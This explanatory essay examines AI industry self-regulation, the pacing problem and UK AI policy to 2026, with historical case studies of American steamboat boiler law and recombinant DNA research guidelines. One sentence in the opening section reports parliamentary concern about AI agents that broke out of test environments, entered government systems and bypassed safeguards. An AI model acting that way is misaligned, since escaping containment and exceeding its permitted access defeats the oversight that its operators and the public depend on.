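# Why governments let AI companies regulate themselves first: slow law, fast technology and the record of self-regulation

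## The argument that AI moves faster than law can

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary AI safety accord at the White House. Trump told reporters that the companies "have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories left open the possibility of legislation later.

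Industry self-regulation means that companies set, monitor and enforce rules on their own conduct, alone or through a joint body. Other industries have done this for decades. British advertisers founded the Advertising Standards Authority in 1962 to police their own advertisements, and American film studios have rated their own films since 1968. Governments that rely on self-regulation for AI usually argue that the technology changes faster than a legislature can write rules for it. Scholars of technology law call this the pacing problem. Regulatory lag is the delay between a technology's wide use or first known harm and the arrival of enforceable rules. The argument comes up most often over frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time, because a handful of companies build them and few people outside those companies know how the models behave.

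### The steps of the argument

The argument starts from how quickly AI changes. The British government published its white paper on AI regulation in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, when much of the public worry was about chatbots that made things up. By November 2026, members of the House of Commons were worrying about AI agents that had broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Legislation moves more slowly. Britain's Online Safety Act, which puts duties on social media companies, started as a white paper in April 2019, became law in October 2023 and began to bind the platforms only in 2025. A law begun in March 2023 on the same timetable would take effect in 2029.

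A rule written in a hurry may aim at the wrong thing and then remain in force. The law professors Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, call such statutes sticky because companies build their businesses around them and inertia keeps them in place. They point to American bills that used the computing power spent on training as a measure of a model's danger, with a threshold that more and more ordinary models will cross. They also cite California's flammability rule for furniture, introduced in 1975 and not rewritten until 2013. Manufacturers across the country met it by adding flame-retardant chemicals, whose health harms became clear only later. Upholstery was not a new technology in 1975, however, so the case is stronger evidence that bad rules last than that regulating a technology early produces them.

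AI companies also know more about their models than regulators do. The people who train a model see its training runs, its failed tests and its first weeks of use inside the company, while a regulator sees what they choose to show. Supporters of this argument conclude that companies should restrain themselves first and that legislators should follow once they know what to require.

That conclusion is weaker than the steps before it. Someone can accept that statutes are slow, and early ones often bad, without wanting companies to police themselves. Dickinson and Frazier, for example, would leave most AI disputes to the courts. Where a statute is unavoidable, they want it to lapse unless legislators renew it (a sunset clause) or to take effect only when an agency has the skill to enforce it (a sunrise clause). Companies' knowledge is at least as good a reason to require them by law to disclose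 it as it is to trust them.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert set out the pacing problem at length in a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued that legislators write most statutes as if technology stood still, so a rule starts to become outdated on the day it takes effect, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have also become slower. People who apply the pacing problem to AI tend to focus on the technology and overlook the slowing institutions, even though governments can change their own procedures.

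Marchant returned to the subject in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), citing nanotechnology as a warning. Fifteen years earlier, some participants in the debate had insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet in 2021 the United States still had no statute specific to it. Marchant takes this as proof that waiting for legislators is irresponsible. But Congress may equally never have wanted such a law, in which case its absence has little to do with pace.

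The Collingridge dilemma is an older and different problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that people can easily steer a technology in its early years, when they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, habits and investments have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. For example, refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, engines and refineries came to depend on it, and British garages still sold leaded petrol widely in the 1990s, long after doctors understood how lead harms children.

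A parliament that could legislate overnight would still face Collingridge's dilemma. The dilemma does not favour waiting either, because each year of delay brings more understanding but leaves less control. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to undo. Some decisions about AI are very hard to undo. For example, nobody can recall an open-weight model once its developer has published the files for anyone to download and run. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

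### Hard law, soft law and the ground between

Hard law consists of rules that a court or public agency can enforce. Soft law consists of pledges, codes, guidelines and standards that create expectations but have no direct legal force. Self-regulation overlaps with soft law but differs from it, because governments write soft law too. More than a dozen governments, for example, have issued guidelines for driverless cars. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that governments had set up more of them than any other kind of body.

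Under co-regulation, companies help write or run the rules and a public authority approves or enforces them. The Advertising Standards Authority operates under both self-regulation and co-regulation. For newspaper advertisements, it is mostly an industry body applying an industry code. For television and radio advertisements, it has worked since 2004 under contract to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which can fine a broadcaster that ignores the Authority's rulings. The two systems can look similar, but they differ in what happens when a company refuses to comply.

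About two-thirds of the 634 programmes had no public mechanism to enforce them. That figure doesn't show whether companies complied, but it is discouraging. Marchant's favourite example of success is stem cell research, where leading journals refuse papers from scientists who cannot show they followed agreed standards. The standards have no legal force, but scientists follow them because their careers depend on publication. Marchant also says the recent conduct of the large technology companies gives little reason to trust them to regulate themselves. So Marchant, the best-known exponent of the pacing problem, wants some outside party to enforce soft law rather than leaving compliance to the companies.

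### Britain's white paper and postponed bill

The British government under Rishi Sunak made this argument in its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, warning that rigid new legislation could hold back innovation and leave the country slower to respond to later advances. It set out five principles, on safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the right to contest a decision, and asked existing regulators to apply them with the powers they already had. It said it might later place a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the principles, when parliamentary time allowed. In February 2024 the government conceded that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, once people understood the risks better.

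Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, ministers said they would seek suitable legislation but named no bill. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that a bill would come the following year. By June 2025 ministers had put off legislating until a later session of Parliament, when they planned to introduce a broader bill.

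At the end of 2026 the UK still has no dedicated AI bill. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to the chair of the Commons committee on 23 September that the government was keeping every kind of intervention under consideration. A few days later, at the Labour Party conference, Narayan declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

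On 12 October, the minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to judge the risks of their own products. The speed of AI is usually given as a reason to hold off legislating, but Narayan gave it as a reason the government might strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a measure to protect essential services that was already in the House of Lords. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October, with detailed regulations and consultation to come later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, order tests of their models and punish refusal.

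Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that countries should agree on international principles for AI before passing national laws. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government is aiming for agreement at a November 2027 summit of the G20, the group of large economies, and has no timetable for a general AI bill. Burnham acknowledged that the pace of the technology might force governments to introduce safeguards sooner. If the summit goes ahead on schedule, it will come four years and eight months after the AI white paper, longer than the Online Safety Act took to go from white paper to statute.

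### Reasons that have nothing to do with speed

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new law on frontier AI in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026. Reynolds said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because Britain might then lose access to the most advanced models and because much of the race is between the United States and China (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Neither reason depends on how long Parliament takes, so Reynolds would presumably object just as much if it could pass the law in a week.

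Some figures support the fear of losing products and investment. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Smith blames regulatory friction, but Britain had no frontier AI statute, so its 7% must be due to other rules or commercial decisions. European law, including the AI Act, can explain at most the remaining four percentage points. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Parliament can do the same for cars and medicines. How far this holds for AI depends on whether developers would rather meet the terms or leave the market, and a medium-sized country cannot be sure which they would choose.

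The argument from rivalry with China is different because it applies to voluntary restraint as much as to law. The worry is that a country that restrains its own companies will lose ground to one that doesn't. A company that holds back a model for two months of testing falls just as far behind whether the law requires the delay or the company chooses it. Anyone who rejects regulation on this ground needs to explain why pledges are harmless, unless they expect the pledges to burden companies very little.

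A shortage of expertise is a better reason, and ministers have been candid about it. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect child workers in the mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. But governments can hire people. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, has more than a hundred technical specialists. It has no right to see the models, though, and depends on developers to grant access voluntarily. The Commons committee pointed out that this guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Yet the same dependence makes officials wary of a new regulator, which they fear would end the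 institute's early access to American models, according to a report in The Guardian cited by Constantin.

The last reason is legislative deadlock, which matters most in the United States. Dickinson and Frazier note that members of Congress introduced hundreds of AI bills in a single session, and that many such bills never passed their chambers. Legislators who cannot agree would have as much trouble passing laws if the technology were not changing.

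### Three objections

Much existing law applies to AI, even where no statute deals with AI specifically. Dickinson and Frazier argue that a company that publishes a false and damaging statement about someone can be liable for defamation whether a person or a model wrote it, and that a maker of defective products is liable for the injuries they cause. Data protection, equality and consumer law already bind British businesses that use AI.

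Existing law has limits. Narayan, the minister, claimed at the party conference that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the position. He said a developer who copies without a licence risks a civil suit from the owners, but nobody has forbidden the training. Copyright law is also harder to apply when the training may have happened abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it dropped its complaint about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Liability also comes only after the harm. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1986 that damages deter too little when the harm could exceed everything the defendant owns, and people fear accidents of that size from frontier models.

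Another objection is that "lag" is too loose a word. The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), separated four problems that people lump together under it:

- New conduct may call for a new rule. No British statute obliges a developer to let a public body test a frontier model before release.
- Nobody may be sure how an old rule applies. Courts have to decide who counts as the publisher of a chatbot's libel.
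- An old rule may catch too much or too little, like a copyright law that reaches training in London and misses the same training abroad.
- A rule may have lost its point, as with a requirement for a driver's mirror in a car that has no driver.

Only the first problem plainly needs new legislation about AI. Courts can settle the second case by case, and the other two often need an amendment or a repeal. So a minister who says that law lags behind AI hasn't identified the problem or explained whether company promises would help. Such promises do nothing to resolve uncertainty about how libel law applies to AI, for instance.

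A law written around a purpose tends to outlast one written around a device. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers so far as is reasonably practicable, and for half a century it has covered machines that its drafters never saw. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that technology-neutral wording is enough. They cite the American Copyright Act of 1976, which Congress wrote to cover media "now known or later developed" and which courts still struggle to apply to AI. They have a point, because a general duty leaves the hard questions to whoever interprets it, and the 1974 act works partly because inspectors and detailed codes support it. The Commons committee suggested a comparable duty on AI developers to prevent harm, alongside more specific rules.

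The bluntest objection is that governments choose to delay. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in six days. In October 2026 the amendment to the cyber bill came a week after Narayan spoke of strengthening the bill, following three and a half years in which governments of both parties had explained why legislation should wait. Defenders of waiting can answer that knowing what to put in a law is harder than passing it quickly. Smith complained that the amendment arrived at the last stage for changes and left about one day for scrutiny. But the objection still partly holds, because the clause would have needed less improvising if ministers had spent the time since 2023 working out what to require.

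### Why a company would restrain itself

Restraint costs money, so a company's managers need a reason to choose it. The reason scholars cite most is fear of regulation. Economists use the term "regulatory threat" for a credible prospect that government will legislate or punish if companies do not restrain themselves. Marchant expects private standards for driverless cars to have some effect because manufacturers want to avoid formal government rules, which could cost them more.

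Liability and insurance also give companies reason to comply. Once most of an industry follows a set of principles, a court may hold a company liable for harm it caused by ignoring them, and an insurer may refuse coverage. Reputation matters most where customers can tell careful suppliers from careless ones. The public and its representatives may also punish a whole industry for one company's accident, so each company has an interest in how its rivals behave. Trump had something like this in mind when he said that the accord's signatories would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). AI weakens all these motives because, as Marchant points out, some forms of restraint, such as not using AI to manipulate customers, directly reduce profit.

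*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models how much firms will restrain themselves under the threat of a law. In the model, firms pollute, and members of the public can organise to win a law against it, but organising is expensive. The firms move first, and if they clean up enough on their own, a law would add too little to justify the expense of a campaign.

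Suppose, as a made-up example, that a law would make firms remove 60 units of harm. The public values each unit removed at £1 million, each costs the firms £0.5 million to remove, and a successful campaign for the law costs £20 million. If the firms do nothing, campaigners can spend £20 million to gain £60 million, so they go ahead, and the firms end up paying £30 million. Now suppose the firms remove 40 units beforehand. The law would add only £20 million of benefit, which just covers the cost of the campaign, so the campaigners have no reason to run it. If the firms removed fewer units, the campaign would still be worthwhile. By removing 40, the firms pay £20 million instead of £30 million, and the public gains £40 million, the same as it would have gained from the law after paying for the campaign.

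On these figures nobody loses and the firms gain, which is the cheerful side of the model. It is also a model of firms doing the least they can get away with. The least shrinks as campaigning becomes dearer. It shrinks too if the campaign may fail, a complication added here to the original. With a probability *p* of success, campaigners compare *p*(60 − *v*) with their costs:

| Cost of a campaign (£ million) | Chance that it wins a law | Units that firms remove voluntarily | Cost to firms (£ million) |
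|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Certain | 40 | 20 |
| 40 | Certain | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the firms do nothing, although the harm and the value of removing it are the same as in the first row. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested their theory on American records of toxic releases and found that firms cut releases more in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. That fits the theory, though residents of those states may also differ in other ways that influence firms.

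Two of the model's assumptions matter for AI. The first is that firms commit themselves before the public decides, and that everyone can see the result, as when a factory installs a filter. A pledge to test AI models carefully is easier to drop and harder to check. Sensible campaigners would discount it, so a company that wants to head off a law has some reason to accept outside inspection, which makes its promise believable. The second assumption is that the threat of legislation is real. "We will legislate wherever necessary", Narayan said in the October speech. Eight weeks later Reynolds said on television that no single country could pass such a law. A developer who believed Reynolds would put the chance of a British statute close to the figure in the bottom row of the table, and would need some other reason to keep opening its models to the AI Security Institute.

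## Steamboat boilers in the United States, 1816 to 1852

For more than twenty years, American steamboat owners had little reason to fear a law. The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened on 9 June 1816, when a boiler on the *Washington* burst during its trial run near Marietta, Ohio, and scalding water killed several of the crew. Congress passed a safety law in 1838, which was ineffective, and a much stronger one in 1852.

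The standard account is the historian John G. Burke's 1966 article, "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power". According to Burke, Americans expected their government to promote industry and never to restrain it, until steamboat explosions changed their minds. Steam technology was also advancing quickly, so the 36 years from 1816 to 1852 at first look like an example of the pacing problem.

### High-pressure steam on the western rivers

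James Watt's low-pressure engines got much of their force from the vacuum left by condensing steam. In a high-pressure engine, the steam pushes the piston directly, so the engine can be smaller and cheaper for the same power. Watt opposed high-pressure steam because the boilers were prone to explode, though *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022), a history of the western steamboat, mentions a suspicion that he was also protecting his business.

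Builders on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries used high-pressure engines anyway. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) explain in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that the engines suited a region with plenty of fuel but little capital or skill. Passengers travelled about 31 million miles on western steamboats in 1825 and 1,420 million in 1852.

The three economists estimated explosions and deaths for each million person-miles, a person-mile being one passenger or crew member carried one mile. Multiplying their yearly rates by their traffic figures gives these totals for the western rivers:

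| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per year | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 95 | 990 | 71 | 280 |
| 1839–1852 | 151 | 1,557 | 111 | 92 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 72 | 28 |

The first row is the least certain, because the mileage printed for 1830 looks like a misprint and the true death toll could be about fifty lower. Even so, travel was becoming safer per mile well before 1852. But traffic grew so fast that the number of people killed each year still rose, and newspaper readers saw those deaths.

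### Why boilers burst

A western boiler was an iron cylinder, partly filled with water, with two wide tubes called flues running through it. Hot gases from the fire passed through the flues, and the surrounding water kept the iron from overheating. If the water fell too low, the exposed iron overheated and weakened, and it could fail at a pressure it normally withstood.

On early boats the pump that fed the boiler ran off the main shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fire going at landings because raising steam again took time. The water boiled away with nothing to replace it, and most explosions happened at or near a dock.

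Rivermen knew that low water in the boiler and explosions went together, but they did not know why. Some people thought that water inside a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. Others thought that water flashed into steam of enormous pressure when it entered an overheated boiler. Many blamed careless engineers. According to *Administration and "The Democracy"*, by the law professor Jerry Mashaw (2008), the *New Haven* blew up in 1830 in circumstances that neither negligence nor any other theory of the time could explain.

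### The Franklin Institute experiments

In February 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed about sixty people, and the House of Representatives asked Samuel Ingham, the Treasury secretary, to look into remedies. Later that year the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, set up a committee on explosions. Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper and offered it money. Alexander Dallas Bache, the scientist who directed the work, asked for about $1,500. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes the funding as the first federal payment for private research.

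Bache's group built a small glass boiler with brass ends and a larger iron one in a brick furnace. When they injected water into a boiler full of hot, dry steam, the pressure fell, and more water made it fall further, which refuted the flash-steam theory. They also showed that water did not break up into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler. In an abandoned quarry outside the city, they raised the pressure in test boilers gradually until the boilers burst, showing that an explosion did not require a sudden surge in pressure. A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, measured how well iron, steel and copper withstood heat.

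The experimenters also found a fault in a French law that required steamboat boilers to carry a piece of alloy that would melt if the boiler overheated, sounding an alarm or letting steam out. Under pressure, the steam forced some of the metals out of the alloy, and what remained no longer gave a reliable warning. To fix this, Bache enclosed the alloy in a metal tube.

The institute reported to the House in 1836 and 1837. It recommended inspection, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. The printers made only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers read it. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a new study by the commissioner of patents, with long extracts from the institute's work.

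### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

| | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Anyone whom a federal district judge considered competent | Salaried local inspectors, one for hulls and one for boilers, under nine supervising inspectors |
| Payment | The owner paid the inspector $5 for the hull and $5 for the boilers | The owner paid $20 to $35 a year to the customs collector, for the Treasury |
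| Boiler test | Twice a year, by whatever method the inspector chose | Once a year, with water at one and a half times the working pressure for high-pressure boilers |
| Engineers | "Competent", with no licence or definition | Licensed each year by the inspectors, who could revoke the licence |
| Main deterrent | Fines, damages and manslaughter charges | Loss of the licence to sail or to work |

Under the 1838 act, a captain could look for a lenient inspector in any port on the route, and inspectors competed for inspection fees. Mashaw reports that the government brought only 18 prosecutions in the first ten years. Nine ended in conviction, and six of those defendants escaped some or all of the penalty. Liability and insurance did little to make owners careful. The act made any explosion evidence of negligence, but many owners had too little money to be worth suing, and by 1842 insurers had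 stopped covering losses from boiler explosions.

Some of the act's few specific rules were mistakes. It required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which may have set off explosions in some conditions. It also required iron rods or chains in the steering gear, which made boats so hard to handle that Congress dropped the rule in 1843.

Congress's 1852 act addressed the known causes of boiler explosions. Inspectors tested boilers by filling them with water and raising the pressure, so that a weak one would leak or split without a blast of steam. They could approve a boiler only if it had an ample water supply "whether such vessel is in motion or not". They could not inspect a boat in which they had an interest, and an inspector who took a private fee lost the job and risked prison. The act's new system did not cover ferries, tugs or boats without passengers.

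Congress still got a detail wrong. It required fusible alloys but did not require that they be protected from the steam. The supervising inspectors could make rules, so they were able to correct this without a new statute. In 1854 they forbade local inspectors to approve any boiler in which steam pressed directly on the alloy.

The 1838 act did little lasting good. Deaths on the western rivers fell from 282 in 1838 to 31 in 1841, but there were 105 in 1842 and 256 in 1850. Langlois and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the act after allowing for the long-term trend, the age of the boats and crowding.

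The 1852 act did much better. Official figures showed 1,571 deaths on the western rivers in the five years before it and 315 in the five years after. Mashaw warns that the earlier number came from newspapers, which exaggerated. The economists' data, which cover only explosions, show a fall from 899 to 232, a smaller drop but still close to three-quarters.

Langlois and colleagues also projected the earlier trend forward to estimate how many explosions would have happened without the law. Their rates imply about 130 between 1853 and 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. The gap was widest in 1853, with 22 expected and 5 actual, and had narrowed to 10 expected and 6 actual by 1860, perhaps because the law brought forward improvements that were coming anyway. Better pumps and gauges were also spreading at the time, so the law may not explain the whole difference. Explosions continued after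 the law passed, including one on the *Sultana* that killed more than 1,500 people on the Mississippi in 1865, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*.

### The arguments against a law

Opponents of regulation said that owners already had every reason to keep their boats from blowing up. Some evidence supports this. Deaths per mile fell by two-thirds between the first two periods in the table, when there was no effective law. In the years just before 1852, owners widely adopted the "doctor", a separate pump that kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat stood at a landing.

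But owners also gained from keeping the fires lit at landings and from hiring cheap engineers, some of whom had trained for only three months. When a boiler burst, the owner lost a boat, but most of the dead were other people. Langlois and colleagues describe no joint code or pledge by the owners, so each one decided alone how much to spend on safety. Some western owners came to want government licensing of engineers. The economists suggest one reason was that an owner who paid for a good engineer could lose business to a rival who did not, and licensing would hold both to the same standard.

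Others objected on grounds of property and liberty. Daniel Webster quoted a member of Congress who wanted the government to mind its own business and "let the people attend to theirs". Burke wrote that owners refused to help Ingham's investigators because they considered the matter beyond the government's right to interfere. Mashaw checked Ingham's letter and found the refusal but no such claim about rights. In 1840 owners protested that steamboats were getting safer and that sailing ships lost far more lives. They were right about the trend, but there was still a case for inspection because passengers had no way to tell a sound boiler from a bad one.

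Doubt about federal power is the weakest explanation for the delay, although Burke stressed it and *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, ranks it among the most serious obstacles. The Supreme Court had confirmed in *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824) that Congress could regulate navigation between states. Burke's main evidence is an 1832 House committee report that questioned whether Congress could dictate how boats were built. But the same committee then proposed a bill that would have required a license for every steamboat and a test of its boilers every three months. Mashaw found that arguments about federal power were noticeably absent when Congress passed the two acts.

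Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and several other states followed, but only Congress could make rules that covered a boat's whole route when it crossed state lines. In 1847 a federal court refused to apply Louisiana's rules to a boat running between New Orleans and Pittsburgh.

### Where the thirty-six years went

The speed of the technology caused very little of the delay. The western engine had reached its mature form by the end of the 1830s, and after that builders mostly added power. Traffic grew quickly, but having more boats did not change how a pressure test worked.

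Lack of knowledge explains more of the delay. The 1832 committee doubted that Congress knew enough to specify how boats should be built, and the blunders of 1838 suggest that its doubt was reasonable. But inspectors could find a weak boiler without a theory of explosions. In 1817 a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council could not say why boilers exploded, but it recommended testing them and fitting two safety valves, one locked. The state legislature ignored the advice, though both ideas reappeared in the 1852 act.

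Even if Congress could have done nothing useful before the Franklin Institute reported in 1836, it took another sixteen years to pass the stronger law of 1852. The Senate Commerce Committee had recommended many of that law's technical rules in 1840, and by then politics was a bigger obstacle than ignorance. Explosions on the western rivers killed more than 1,400 people between 1841 and 1852, though passing the law earlier would not have saved all of them.

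Most opponents of regulation were Democrats, but Presidents Jackson and Van Buren, also Democrats, both asked for legislation. Disasters moved Congress more than presidents did. An explosion in New York harbour in 1824 led to a bill, which failed because Congress was busy with other business, and the explosion of the *Helen McGregor* led to the experiments. In early 1838 the Senate passed a safety bill, but the House would not act on it. On 25 April the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, killing at least 150 of the about 300 people on board, and the bill was law by 7 July.

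## Recombinant DNA research, 1974 to 1982

Molecular biologists asked for limits on recombinant DNA before it had harmed anyone, whereas Congress passed its first steamboat safety law only after explosions had killed hundreds of people. Biologists make recombinant DNA by using enzymes to cut DNA from two different organisms and then joining the pieces. A host cell, usually a bacterium, takes in the joined DNA, copies it each time the cell divides, and may produce the protein that the foreign gene encodes.

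*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces worry about recombinant DNA to 1971. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course about a plan to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some laboratory animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that escaped bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene, and Mertz dropped the experiment. In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to put frog genes into *E. coli*, and other laboratories began planning similar work.

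### The pause and the Asilomar conference

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or a toxin-making ability they lacked. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signers admitted relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". They called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds much American medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines.

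Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. There were no inspectors, so in practice this means no breach came to light. The pause was also fairly easy to comply with, because it lasted only seven months and other recombinant DNA work could continue.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 150 people attended, including 52 foreign scientists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976). The summary statement of the Asilomar Conference said most of the work should go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. It advised against a few experiments altogether, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. It also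 recommended that precautions start strict and change as biologists learned more.

NIH adopted the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules while its new committee wrote three drafts of more detailed guidelines. Most of those who wrote to criticise one draft thought it too lax. Donald Fredrickson, the director, released the final guidelines on 23 June 1976, and they were stricter than Asilomar's, as NIH (1976) noted in its announcement. He did not wait for the environmental review that federal law required, because he thought dangerous organisms were more likely to escape if laboratories had no rules.

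### Matching containment to risk

*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes in detail the two kinds of barrier that the guidelines combined. One of them, physical containment, had four levels. P1 meant ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory. P2 and P3 added special procedures and equipment, such as safety cabinets and air pressure kept below that of the surrounding building. P4 required an isolated facility of the kind built for the most dangerous germs.

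Biological containment relied on hosts that survive poorly outside a laboratory. At the lowest level, EK1, biologists used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the human bowel. For EK2, they had to weaken the strain or the DNA that carried the foreign gene, for example by making the bacteria sensitive to bile salts. They also had to show in laboratory tests that the foreign DNA would almost never survive elsewhere. EK3 required tests in animals as well.

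The required combination depended mainly on where the foreign DNA came from. These were the levels for "shotgun" experiments, in which a biologist inserts a mixture of unidentified fragments:

| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 | EK1 |
| Harmless plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
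| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates | P4, or P3 with EK3 | EK2, or EK3 with P3 |

Primate DNA ranked highest because it was the most likely to carry viruses or genes that would work in people. In early 1977 NIH had not yet certified any EK3 system, so primate experiments could go ahead only in the few P4 laboratories. A biologist who purified a fragment to 99% and showed that it contained no harmful genes could use containment one level lower on either scale. NIH banned six classes of experiment, including any deliberate release of a recombinant organism into the environment.

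This scale was based on guesses, since nobody had measured whether cloning bird DNA was more dangerous than cloning plant DNA. But with it, laboratories knew exactly what to do, and NIH had something definite to revise.

### Grants, companies and breaches

NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants. Applicants had to estimate an experiment's hazards and describe how they would contain them. The applicant's institution certified the facilities, and the panel that judged a proposal's scientific merit also reviewed its safety plan. NIH sent the guidelines to about 25,000 grantees and contractors, and other federal agencies applied them to the researchers they funded. Fredrickson also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment, a weaker version of the journal rule that Marchant admires in stem cell research.

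Companies that took no federal money did not have to follow the NIH guidelines. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, reported that most had decided to comply voluntarily. Some submitted their plans to NIH for approval. Johnson did not count the companies that complied, and NIH had no authority to check, so there is much less evidence about industry than about universities.

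Some university researchers broke the rules. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. He had mistaken an approved carrier for a certified one. Yi reports that scientists there discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the same university wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". NIH learned only through a local citizen's complaint that a Harvard researcher might be doing work that required a higher containment level than his laboratory had. Investigators later found that he had essentially followed the guidelines but had lacked NIH's approval.

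Yi concludes that the race to clone insulin offers little evidence of effective regulation. The breach supports that view, but another episode in the race counts partly against it. Boyer, who co-founded Genentech in 1976, wanted to avoid the P4 laboratory that cloning the natural human gene would require. Genentech therefore paid chemists to build an artificial gene. NIH's rules mainly covered unknown fragments of natural DNA, so they didn't apply to the artificial gene, and in 1978 the company's bacteria produced human insulin. Boyer was avoiding regulation, but using an artificial gene also removed much of the hazard that had worried the regulators.

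### The Cambridge ordinance

While NIH was finishing its guidelines, Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mayor Alfred Vellucci read about it in a June 1976 newspaper article and called hearings. Time's *Doomsday* quoted his warning that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". He also asked why Harvard wanted to do this work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country.

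Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the hearings turned recombinant DNA from a research policy issue into a public health issue. This mattered legally because a city's public health powers cover everyone within its limits, whoever pays for their research. The council imposed a three-month moratorium, later extended by four months, and appointed a review board of residents that included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. Scheffler says the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work, while *Time* reports that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to stop P3 research.

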